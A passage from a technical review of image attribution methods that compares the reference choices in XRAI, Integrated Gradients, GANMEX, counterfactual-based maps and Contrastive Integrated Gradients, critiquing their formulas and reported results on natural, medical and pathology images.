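$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

Here $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment that the mask does not yet cover, so the gain is the average score of the pixels the segment would add. A segment that adds 400 pixels with a total score of 0.2 has a gain of 0.0005. One that adds 100 pixels with a total score of 0.1 has a gain of 0.001, so it enters the mask first. XRAI adds the segment with the highest gain, recalculates the gains of the others and repeats until the mask fills the image or no segments remain. It ranks segments by the order in which they enter the mask. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top-ranked 3% of the area covers one bird and the top 10% covers both.

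According to a footnote in the paper, the published results come from a variant that calculates the gain on the union of the segment and the mask, but Kapishnikov and colleagues add that the version printed above can do better.

### The equal-weight argument

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that black and white together treat all pixels alike, because a pixel's distances from the two references always sum to one:

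$$|x - 0| + |x - 1| = 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

They conclude that every pixel has an equal chance of contributing. The identity is correct, but IG does not use absolute distances. It multiplies by $x - 0$ and $x - 1$, and the second of these is negative for every pixel darker than white:

| Brightness $x$ | Weight from black, $x$ | Weight from white, $x - 1$ | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of signed weights |
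|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a pixel's average gradient is the same on both fades, its combined score is that gradient times $2x - 1$, which is zero at mid-grey. The mid-grey patch in the earlier brightness example scored zero under $S$ for the same reason. For a linear classifier, whose gradient $w_i$ for each pixel is the same everywhere, the average of the two maps is

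$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[w_i x_i + w_i (x_i - 1)\big] = w_i \big(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

This is exactly the IG map for a single mid-grey reference. In that case, adding the white reference moves the blind spot from black to grey instead of removing it.

Whether this affects XRAI depends on whether it combines signed or absolute scores. The paper gives no formula for merging the two maps, but the rest of the method only makes sense with signed scores. The gain sums the scores $A_i$ without taking absolute values, and regions with more positive sums count as more important. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, which documents a commercial version, likewise describes ordering the segments from most to least positive. Whether XRAI sums or averages the two maps doesn't affect the ranking, because averaging only halves every score.

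The signs of the attribution scores are needed to tell objects apart. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals' regions contain pixels with positive and negative scores for "cat", but the scores sum to a positive number over the cat and a negative number over the dog. Taking absolute values would make the dog look like evidence for the cat. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain the signs of these sums with completeness: if adding the cat to an empty image raises the probability of "cat" from near 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, the dog's region should score −0.4.

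So the equal-weight guarantee does not apply to the scores that XRAI uses. In a real network, the gradients on the two fades usually differ, so the scores only partly cancel. Suppose a grey pixel on an elephant's flank has an average gradient of 0.6 on the fade from black and 0.4 on the fade from white. Its two scores are 0.3 and −0.2, and their sum is 0.1, which is smaller in magnitude than the pixel's score in either map alone.

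Completeness limits the damage. Over the whole image, the combined scores sum to

$$\big[p_c(x) - p_c(\text{black})\big] + \big[p_c(x) - p_c(\text{white})\big] = 2p_c(x) - p_c(\text{black}) - p_c(\text{white})$$

With a probability of 0.95 for the photograph and nearly 0 for both references, the scores total about 1.9. They therefore can't cancel everywhere, but credit can shift from grey regions to lighter or darker ones. Google Cloud recommends XRAI for natural photographs and plain IG for low-contrast images such as X-rays. It doesn't explain why, but low-contrast images often consist largely of middle greys, where cancellation is most likely.

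XRAI uses two references for coverage. Its formula adds the two maps, so it does not contrast black with white. Subtracting the maps would cancel the photograph's own probability, as it does in $D$.

### Results from 2019 and a later test

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI on ImageNet validation images with two networks, ResNet50-V2 and Inception. They blurred each image and then restored its regions or pixels in order of importance. At each stage they recorded the network's accuracy and the probability of the original class as a share of its value for the intact image. They plotted both against the compressed file size of the partly restored image, as an estimate of how much information it contained. The table gives the area under each curve, where higher is better:

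| Method | ResNet50-V2, probability | ResNet50-V2, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random references | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |

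Adding a white reference to the black one raises IG's result by 0.05 to 0.07 in every column. Switching from IG to XRAI with both references adds another 0.09 to 0.17, so ranking regions seems to help more than adding the second reference. The paper doesn't report XRAI with only a black reference, so it's unclear how much the white reference contributes once the method works with regions.

Four random references did better than black and white in three of the four columns. Kapishnikov and colleagues still prefer black and white, because random references produce a different map on every run and can leave spurious patterns, and using four takes twice as long. Grad-CAM is ahead of XRAI on one measure and very close on the others, although Kapishnikov and colleagues write that XRAI outperforms all other methods.

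This test favours connected regions. Scattered pixels compress badly, so a grainy map reaches a given file size after restoring fewer pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because they thought plotting against area would unfairly penalise connected regions. The edge detector's result is a reason for caution about the test, because the detector doesn't use the classifier but still beat IG with a black reference on accuracy for ResNet50-V2.

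"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" also compares the maps with hand-drawn object outlines for ImageNet images. On one measure, the area under the ROC curve, IG scored 0.710 with black and 0.729 with black and white, Grad-CAM scored 0.742, and XRAI scored 0.836. Adding the white reference again accounts for only a small part of XRAI's gain over IG with black alone.

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found a similar order on medical images. The test used 500 photographs of skin lesions and a ResNet-18 network trained to recognise melanoma. Each map was scored by its overlap with the lesion's outline, averaged over 19 cut-offs. XRAI scored 0.184, Grad-CAM 0.115 and IG with an all-zero reference 0.061. LIME came second with 0.141. It also scores regions, but estimates their effects by altering the image many times and fitting a simple model to the outputs.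 XRAI did much worse on small lesions (0.106) than on large ones (0.254). Overlap measures how well a map finds the lesion, which may not be what the classifier relied on. If the classifier relied on the surrounding skin, an accurate map would have low overlap.

### Averaging over many references

Nothing in the method requires exactly two references. In the same year, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced Expected Gradients, which averages IG over images from the training data:

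$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\, \alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The method randomly draws a training image $x'$ and a position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the gradient at that point of the fade between $x'$ and the input image by their pixel difference, and averages over many draws. Each draw needs only one gradient. The scores sum to the output for the input image minus the average output over the references.

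Erion and colleagues wanted scores that took little enough compute to use during training, where they penalised networks when neighbouring pixels had very different scores. They compared the scores themselves on synthetic data, where Expected Gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins such as 3.731 against 3.667. Their reported p-value of 0.00007 treats the measures as independent, but all 18 are variations on keeping or removing the top-ranked features of the same kind of data.

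*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks which fixed colours the average should include, and why. Drawing references from data answers this question, but the article also asks whether it only postpones the problem, since someone must still choose the distribution. The average also converges more slowly than IG with a single reference, so it needs more gradients to satisfy completeness equally well.

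Expected Gradients gives every reference the same weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, choose the weights separately for each image. They use six references by default: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its four corners, and two images of random noise. For each reference $k$, they compute an IG map and mask pixels in order of their score until the class score falls to half its original value. The number of pixels this takes, $D_k$, determines the reference's weight:

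$$\text{WG}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\, \text{IG}_i(x; x'_k), \qquad w_k = \frac{1/D_k}{\sum_j 1/D_j}$$

If one map halves the score after 1,000 pixels and another after 4,000, the first reference gets four times the weight of the second.

Tran and colleagues compared this with equal weights on seven networks, using correctly classified images from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of photographs with object outlines. In a deletion test, which masks the top-ranked pixels and tracks the class score, weighting lowered the average area under the curve from 0.058 to 0.043 (lower is better). Overlap with the object outlines rose from 0.407 to 0.455. Weighting scored better on both measures for every network, but it took 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60.

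The deletion result is weaker evidence than it looks because the weights already favour references whose maps do well when the top-ranked pixels are masked, which is what the deletion test measures. The overlap result avoids this circularity, but it measures agreement with outlines. The paper calls its equal-weight comparison Expected Gradients, but that version averages the same six artificial images rather than images from the training data, so the experiments don't show that six weighted references beat a large sample of real photographs.

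### What an average hides

Averaging over references makes a pixel unlikely to score zero just because it matches one of them, and it reduces the influence of any odd reference. But it also makes the comparison less definite, because the input is no longer compared with a single reference. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows this for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features by averaging each feature's contribution over every order of adding them. It proves that scores against a set of references are averages of the scores against each reference alone.

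One of their examples is a model that recommends hiring movers only if they are male and good at lifting. The model recommends a man who lifts well. The table splits his scores by the applicants used as references:

| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, poor lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
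| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The average makes sex look nearly irrelevant, though the model never recommends a woman, because 90% of the applicants are male, like this man. When he is compared only with the women, sex gets half the credit. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing references to fit the question, which here could be why the model chose him over a woman or over another man.

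An average over reference images has the same weakness. With black and white references, a patch that scores 0.02 against one and 0.50 against the other gets the same 0.26 as a patch that scores 0.26 against both. In Weighted Integrated Gradients, the weights also change with the input image, so the map for one photograph may mostly reflect a comparison with black and the map for the next a comparison with noise. A reader comparing the two maps needs to see the weights. The method already produces a separate map for each reference, so showing those maps as well would take no further gradient computations.

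## A similar image of another class as the reference

In the hiring example, the model's preference for men became visible only when the reference applicants were women. Similarly, when someone asks why a classifier chose crested auklet and not the similar red-faced cormorant, a good reference is an image of a cormorant that otherwise resembles the photograph as closely as possible. Black, white and noise images don't suit this question because none of them shows a cormorant. Replacing a patch with content from the cormorant image gives the auklet a cormorant's beak, whereas a grey square only hides the beak. Methods that contrast classes without a second image, such as weighted contrast, can show that the beak favours the auklet, but not what a cormorant would have there instead.

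### Swapping regions between two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from two real photographs. The classifier assigns the query image $I$ to class $c$ and the distractor image $I'$ to class $c'$. The method searches for the fewest regions it can copy from the distractor into the query to change the prediction to $c'$.

The copying happens inside the network. Its convolutional layers $f$ turn an image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describe one part of the image, and the remaining layers turn the grid into log-probabilities. The edited grid is

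$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

The vector $a$ has a 1 for each query cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, so a beak on the left of one photograph can replace a beak on the right of the other. The aim is to make $c'$ the predicted class while replacing as few cells as possible.

There are too many combinations to check, so Goyal and colleagues use a greedy search. It tests every pairing of one query cell with one distractor cell and keeps the swap that gives $c'$ the highest log-probability. It then repeats, leaving out earlier edits, until $c'$ is more probable than $c$. On a 7-by-7 grid, the first round tests 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps. Each of these tests computes a two-reference score $D$ for the log-probability of $c'$, with the query's own cell as the first reference and the distractor's cell as the second.

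Handwritten digits needed 2.67 edits on average and Sanskrit characters 1.46. Photographs of 200 bird species needed 7.4 when the second species was random and 5.3, about a tenth of the grid, when it had similar attributes. The best cell to replace was the same 78% of the time when the distractor was swapped for another of the same species, but only 42% of the time when it was swapped for one of a different species. The map therefore depends mostly on the distractor's class and less on which photograph represents it.

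Some swaps don't make sense to a person, such as one that replaced a bird's head with the distractor's long legs. Swapped regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) allow only swaps between matching parts and use several distractors at once. They report that their explanations match parts 27% more consistently and that their search is about ten times faster. A cell in a deep layer also depends on a much wider area of the image than its own square, so replacing a cell is only roughly the same as replacing a patch.

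Goyal and colleagues also used the swaps to teach 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. Students scored 71.1% on a later test if they had only been told when an answer was wrong, 74.3% if they had also seen Grad-CAM heatmaps and 78.8% if they had seen the swapped regions. The advantage over Grad-CAM had a confidence level of only 51%, so the study doesn't show that swaps teach better than heatmaps.

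### GANMEX: the nearest realistic image

Two real photographs also differ in pose, lighting and background, and a map that compares them can pick up all of this. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, therefore define the reference as the realistic image of the target class $t$ that lies closest to the input:

$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in G_t} \|x - \tilde{x}\|$$

Here $G_t$ contains every realistic image of class $t$, whether or not it is in the training data. Nobody can list that set, so Shih and colleagues replace membership with two probabilities. $R(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that an image is realistic, and $p_t(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's probability for the target class:

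$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \big( \|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log p_t(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

The realism term is essential because, without it, the lowest-loss solution is often an adversarial example, an image with changes that flip the prediction but are too small to see.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) approximates this minimum. Its generator produces images, its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. Shih and colleagues chose StarGAN, whose generator takes an image and a class and returns a version of the image in that class. StarGAN normally trains its own network to check the class. Shih and colleagues replaced that network with the classifier they wanted to explain, kept its weights fixed, and added a penalty for every pixel that the generator changes. In a test with coloured digits, generators without this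 penalty sometimes changed the colour, even though colour was unrelated to the class.

The resulting image can serve as the reference for Integrated Gradients (IG), occlusion and similar methods. Shih and colleagues explain the score of the original class minus that of the target class, so their maps contrast classes as well as references. For example, to turn a 0 into a 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped stroke, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The attribution scores then concentrate on the strokes that changed, which shows why the digit is a 0 and not a 6.

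For a test with a known answer, they used composite images of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, and treated each of the four combinations as a class. When two classes share an object or a scene, only the part that differs should get a score. The table gives the average absolute score per pixel in the shared part divided by the average in the part that differs. Lower is better, and a value above 1 means the shared part has the higher average.

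| Reference for IG | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the target class, averaged | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX has the best result in both columns, but 1.027 still fails the test. IG gives zero to any pixel that matches the reference. If the generator had changed only the scene, the object would have scored zero, so the generator must have altered the object too.

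Results on other measures were mixed. One test inverts pixels in order of their score and tracks the difference between the two class scores. Over the first 100 pixels on handwritten digits, IG scored 1.421 with GANMEX and 0.614 with zeros (higher is better). But on tests that change one pixel at a time, averaging over random images of the target class usually did better. On photographs of house numbers, averaging scored 0.548 on one of these tests, against 0.270 for GANMEX.

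### The model-randomisation test

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network's weights become random. The model-randomisation test randomises the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and recomputes the map after each step. On handwritten digits, IG, occlusion and the related method DeepLIFT failed with an all-zero reference because their maps still showed the digit after randomisation. With this reference, the pixel difference in the IG formula is the digit itself. With GANMEX references, the maps broke up as the weights became random.

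Shih and colleagues then trained a similar GAN that learned the classes without the classifier. Its references looked much like those from GANMEX, but randomising the classifier hardly changed the maps. This suggests that GANMEX passes the randomisation test mainly because its reference image changes with the classifier, and that the gradients contribute less. A generator trained without the classifier can therefore lead to a map that looks sensible but would be nearly the same for a network with random weights.

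### Copying the difference back

In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) add a direct check on the map. For every pair of classes, they train a cycle-GAN, a network that translates images between the two classes in both directions. The network turns a real image $x_R$ of class $i$ into a counterfactual image $x_C$ of class $j$. They keep the pair of images only if the classifier gives $x_C$ a probability of at least 0.8 for class $j$. They then run an attribution method between the two images. With IG, the fade runs from the real image to the counterfactual, and the scores explain the probability of class $j$.

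A threshold on the absolute scores gives a mask $m$ of the most important pixels. After smoothing the mask's edges, they copy the masked part of the real image into the counterfactual and measure how far the original class recovers:

$$\Delta = p_i\big((x_C)_{m \leftarrow x_R}\big) - p_i(x_C)$$

This is the two-reference score $D$ for the region $m$, with the generated image as the surroundings. The method chooses the mask that minimises the fraction of the image covered minus $\Delta$. For example, if a mask covering 5% of the image gives a $\Delta$ of 0.85 and one covering 30% gives 0.88, the values are −0.80 and −0.58, so the method keeps the smaller mask.

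Lowering the threshold step by step produces a curve of $\Delta$ against mask area. The area under this curve, which Eckstein and colleagues call the DAC score, is close to 1 if a tiny region restores the original class. They tested four datasets:

- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.
- Synapses, electron microscope images of fly synapses that release one of six neurotransmitters. Human experts cannot tell these apart by eye.
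- Disc-A, synthetic images with an odd or even number of triangles.
- Disc-B, synthetic images in which the class is whichever of three shapes is missing.

| Dataset | IG, zero reference | IG, counterfactual | DeepLIFT, counterfactual | Pixel difference alone | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
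| Disc-B | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual improves IG on every dataset, and most of all on Disc-B, where IG with a zero reference does no better than a random map. But the pixel difference between the two images, which doesn't use the classifier's gradients, does as well as IG on three of the four datasets. On those three, the gain comes from having a well-matched pair of images, and the attribution method adds much only on the synapses.

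The comparison also puts ordinary maps at a disadvantage. Copying a pixel that is identical in both images changes nothing, so a map that marks shared evidence uses up mask area without raising $\Delta$. A low DAC score shows that a map locates the difference between two classes poorly, but the map may still correctly mark what supports the class taken alone.

In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identifies the neurotransmitter of a single synapse with 87% accuracy. Attribution maps computed from one image at a time highlighted areas too large and variable to interpret, possibly because the maps responded to the synapse's orientation or the thickness of the tissue section. Comparing pairs of images instead revealed subtle differences between the transmitter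 types. The Funke Lab has since developed this approach into QuAC (2024), which it also tested on synthetic cells with known class differences.

### Evidence that both images share

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proves that IG gives the ideal result when the reference differs from the input only in the features responsible for the prediction, which makes it a perfect counterfactual. Every other pixel matches the reference and so scores zero.

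Evidence common to both images gets no credit. An apple and an orange are both round, so if the reference differs from the input only in colour, the outline scores zero, even if the classifier would recognise neither fruit without it. A zero is correct for the question "why apple and not orange?", since roundness doesn't separate the two. But it doesn't show that the classifier ignores shape when recognising an apple.

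A worse problem arises when the classifier uses two features to separate the classes and the counterfactual changes only one. Suppose a classifier distinguishes auklets from cormorants by beak and crown. Each feature adds 2 to the log-odds for "auklet" if it looks like an auklet's and subtracts 5 if it looks like a cormorant's. The photograph of an auklet has log-odds of 4, or a probability of 0.98. Changing only the beak or only the crown lowers the log-odds to −3, or a probability of 0.05. If the two edits are equally small, both images are equally good counterfactuals. With either image as the reference, IG on the log-odds gives 7 to the feature that was changed and 0 to the other.

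Copying the content back does not reveal the omission, because this check compares only the two images in the pair, and the crown is the same in both. If the generator changed the beak, restoring the auklet's beak raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.98, which is a perfect result. This is strong evidence about the beak, because it comes from changing the image and not from the attribution formula. The check would also expose a map that highlights a region the classifier ignores, since copying that region back would have no effect.

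Using several counterfactuals helps if they differ in the right way. Averaging over both images in the example would give the beak and the crown 3.5 each. But a generator may never produce the second image, because GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which they produce only a few of the possible variations. Eckstein and colleagues warn that their method can miss features for this reason. They also discard every image that the cycle-GAN fails to translate, which may leave an unrepresentative sample. Their method also requires one cycle-GAN per pair of classes, so six neurotransmitters need 15 and the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 499,500.

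### How much depends on the generator

Geiger and colleagues compared two generators on medical images. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and adjusts the code until the classifier labels the patient healthy. A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it in steps that lead towards a healthy version, without using the classifier. The table gives the share of the total score that falls outside the area annotators marked as diseased, so lower is better. The first column covers recordings of pressure in the oesophagus. Disease can appear there as missing pressure, so a zero reference matches the diseased region itself.

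| Map | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, all zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| IG, random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| IG, autoencoder counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| IG, diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Pixel difference alone, autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

A generated healthy version of the same image works better than a healthy image of someone else, which supports requiring a close match, though pathology methods that take tissue from the opposite class work without one. Neither generator is best throughout. On a second measure of overlap for the oesophagus recordings, the autoencoder scored 0.32 and the diffusion model 0.23. The pixel difference alone does badly here, unlike in the experiments with digits and shapes, so the autoencoder must have changed much besides the disease. IG partly corrects for this by giving little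 weight to changes that don't affect the classifier's output. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals changed the shares in the table by at most 0.02.

Agreement with annotators is also an imperfect test of what the classifier uses. Geiger and colleagues built a map with no score outside the area the annotators marked, then replaced pixels in the map's order. The classifier's confidence did not fall quickly on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier relies on tissue outside the marked area, or the replaced pixels disturbed it in other ways. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

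*Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the influence of a generator by searching for a small change to the pixels that lowers the logit of the predicted class, raises that of the rival and leaves the others nearly the same. It then compares the network's internal feature maps before and after the change, averaging over several such changes. However, the search uses the same kind of algorithm that produces adversarial examples, so the altered image may contain nothing that a person would recognise as the rival class.

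Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. For a scan classified as healthy, their method finds the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased and looks up a small set of pixels that is sufficient for that diagnosis. It then moves the pixel values in a small area of the healthy scan step by step towards the values in that set. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries a larger area.

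On 560 brain scans that the classifier had labelled tumour-free, the better version of this method changed the prediction in 85% of cases while staying within a fixed limit on visible change. The GAN used for comparison also changed most predictions, but its outputs were far from the originals and much more alike than the originals were, which suggests that it had learned to make the same change to every image. On 277 skin images, the method did best under tight limits, while the GAN and a diffusion model succeeded more often when large changes were allowed.

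The edits are not meant to look realistic, because Kelly and colleagues want to know what the classifier will label as a tumour. The edits are less informative about location, because in these experiments they centred each one on the position of the abnormality in the other patient's scan. A successful edit shows that a change at that position is enough to alter the prediction, but another position might have worked as well or better.

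Other recent work keeps the generator and restricts where it can make changes. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) lets it alter only a region chosen in advance, which a user can draw by hand. MaskDiME, a faster diffusion method by Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), selects regions that matter to the decision and edits only those. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, a 2026 workshop paper, collects gradients during a trial edit and turns them into a mask for the final edit.

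That paper also shows how much the edits can still differ. It compared seven ways of making the edit on 100 images, turning sorrel horses into zebras and zebras into sorrels. Each changed the prediction in at least 95% of cases, but the average similarity to the original ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In the example shown, almost every variant put stripes on the horse, but their position and quality varied, and some variants also altered the background. A mask reduces this variation by limiting in advance where the two images can differ. If IG then uses the edited image as its reference, every pixel that the mask protected from change scores zero, so a well-localised map may only reproduce the mask.

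## Tissue from the opposite class: Contrastive Integrated Gradients

GANMEX and similar methods generate a reference that closely matches the input. This would be hard for a whole-slide image, a digital scan of a tissue section that can contain several billion pixels. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo et al., 2025) uses real tissue instead. To explain why a classifier finds tumour in a slide, it compares the slide with tissue taken at random from slides without tumour. This reference tissue differs from the slide in its details as well as its class.

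### A slide as a bag of patches

A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of small patches. One network, the encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers called features. A second network combines the features of all the patches into one prediction for the slide. Researchers call this approach multiple instance learning and the collection of patches a bag.

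The second network receives only one label per slide during training. A slide counts as "tumour" if at least one of its patches contains tumour, so most patches in a positive slide may show healthy tissue, and the patches themselves are unlabelled. A map of patch scores therefore helps a pathologist decide where to look. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, point out that making such a map requires explaining only the second network, because each patch already has its own features.

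Choosing a reference is harder for features than for pixels. Setting every pixel to zero still gives an image, but a list of zero features may not correspond to any tissue, and the second network may still treat it as evidence for some class. Vu and colleagues also reject the average features of the dataset, which are biased towards the most common class, and patches drawn from the whole dataset, which may come from the same class as the slide. They use patches from 30 slides of the opposite class, taking the same number from each. In their kidney and lung datasets, where every slide contains cancer, the opposite class is another type of cancer.

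### The formula and its total

Contrastive Integrated Gradients (CIG) is Integrated Gradients (IG) with a different output to explain. Let $x$ hold the features of all the patches in the slide, $x'$ those of the reference patches, and $f$ the logits of all classes. IG explains one class's output. CIG explains the squared distance between the current logits and the reference's logits:

$$G(z) = \|f(z) - f(x')\|^2 = \sum_c \big(f_c(z) - f_c(x')\big)^2$$

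$$\text{CIG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

CIG uses only one reference, both as the start of the path and as the point from which it measures the logits. Unlike $D$, CIG does not subtract one patch score from another.

The chain-rule proof of completeness for IG works for any differentiable output, so it also applies to $G$:

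$$\sum_i \text{CIG}_i(x; x') = G(x) - G(x') = \|f(x) - f(x')\|^2$$

because the distance is zero at the reference.

Using real tissue as the reference makes both ends of the path realistic, but not necessarily the points between them. The subtraction $x - x'$ pairs each patch of the slide with an unrelated patch from another slide. Halfway along the path, the second network receives the average of the two patches' features, which may not resemble the features of any tissue.

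### What the squared distance measures

The squared distance shows how far the logits have moved, but not in which direction. With two classes, the total and the log-odds can differ greatly:

| Change in tumour logit | Change in normal logit | Total of CIG scores | Change in log-odds for tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 18 | +6 |
| −3 | +3 | 18 | −6 |
| +3 | +3 | 18 | 0 |
| +6 | −6 | 72 | +12 |

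The first two rows have the same total, although the evidence favours tumour in one and normal tissue in the other. In the third row both logits rise equally, so the probabilities don't change, but the scores still sum to 18. The first and last rows show that doubling the change in the logits quadruples the total.

The gradient of $G$ shows how the individual scores arise:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i} = 2 \sum_c \big(f_c(z) - f_c(x')\big) \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_i}$$

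Each class's logit gradient has a weight equal to the distance that class's logit has already moved. All the weights are zero at the reference, so the start of the path contributes little. If the second network is linear, the integral has a simple form. Writing $\Delta f_c$ for the total change in class $c$'s logit and $\text{IG}^c$ for the IG map of that logit,

$$\text{CIG}_i = \sum_c \Delta f_c \cdot \text{IG}^c_i$$

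When the tumour logit changes by +3 and the normal logit by −3, the CIG map is three times the tumour map minus three times the normal map, so it contrasts the two classes. When the changes are −3 and +3, both signs flip. A positive score therefore means that a feature moved the logits in the direction of their overall change, whether that was towards tumour or towards normal.

When the classifier gets a tumour slide right, the overall direction of the logit changes is usually clear, so the signed scores can separate evidence for tumour from evidence against it. Suppose the network is linear and each patch has only one feature. Patch A raises the tumour logit by 4 and lowers the normal logit by 4, while patch B lowers the tumour logit by 1 and raises the normal logit by 1. The overall changes are +3 and −3. Patch A scores 3 × 4 + (−3) × (−4) = 24 and patch B scores 3 × (−1) + (−3) × 1 = −6,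 for a total of 18.

However, the published maps don't show these signs. Vu and colleagues score a patch by averaging the absolute values of its feature scores, so patch B appears with an importance of 6. The displayed scores then sum to 30, and completeness no longer holds for the map a pathologist sees. The map also doesn't distinguish positive from negative evidence, which Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues require of a slide map.

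Applying IG to the tumour logit minus the normal logit, with the same reference tissue, would preserve the direction and ignore shifts common to both logits. GANMEX explains this kind of difference, but the CIG experiments don't compare against it.

### A bound that conflicts with completeness

Vu and colleagues also give an upper limit for the score of a single feature. It assumes a constant $L$ such that two inputs a distance $d$ apart never have logits more than $Ld$ apart:

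$$|\text{CIG}_i| \le \tfrac{2}{3} L^2\, \|x - x'\|\, |x_i - x'_i|$$

The proof of this limit differentiates with respect to the endpoint $x$, while the proof of completeness differentiates with respect to the point on the path. Moving the endpoint moves the point at position $\alpha$ by $\alpha$ times as much, so the derivative in the first proof has an extra factor of $\alpha$. It is at most $2L^2\alpha^2\|x - x'\|$, compared with $2L^2\alpha\|x - x'\|$ in the completeness proof. Integrating these bounds over $\alpha$ gives constants of $\tfrac{2}{3}L^2$ and $L^2$, respectively.

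A network with one input and one logit, $f(x) = x$, shows that the two results are incompatible. Take $x' = 0$ and $x = 1$, so $L = 1$ and the squared change in the logit is 1. With the derivative from the completeness proof, the score is $\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$, which exceeds the limit of 2/3. With the other derivative, the score is $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 2/3$, which equals the limit but violates completeness. For CIG to satisfy completeness, the constant must be $L^2$, a limit this example reaches exactly. The experiments don't use the bound, so the correction doesn't affect them.

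### Results on three cancer datasets

To test the maps, Vu and colleagues adapted the restoration test that Kapishnikov and colleagues used for XRAI. They start with a bag of patches from the opposite class and replace them with patches from the slide, highest-scoring first. They check the prediction after each of the first ten patches, then at widening intervals up to 500 patches, then at percentages of the slide up to 99%. Better maps score higher on both MIL-AIC, the area under the curve of correct predictions, and MIL-SIC, the area under the curve of the correct class's probability.

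They used three public datasets: CAMELYON16, which contains lymph nodes with and without spread of breast cancer, TCGA-RCC, with three types of kidney cancer, and TCGA-Lung, with two types of lung cancer. The two classifiers were CLAM, a widely used model that weights patches by learned attention, and a simpler network labelled MLP. Besides IG, the comparison included the plain gradient, Expected Gradients and Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), which concentrates on the part of the path where the model makes its decision. All the path methods used 50 steps and the same opposite-class reference. The table gives MIL-AIC:

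| Class | Random, CLAM | IG, CLAM | IDG, CLAM | CIG, CLAM | IG, MLP | IDG, MLP | CIG, MLP |
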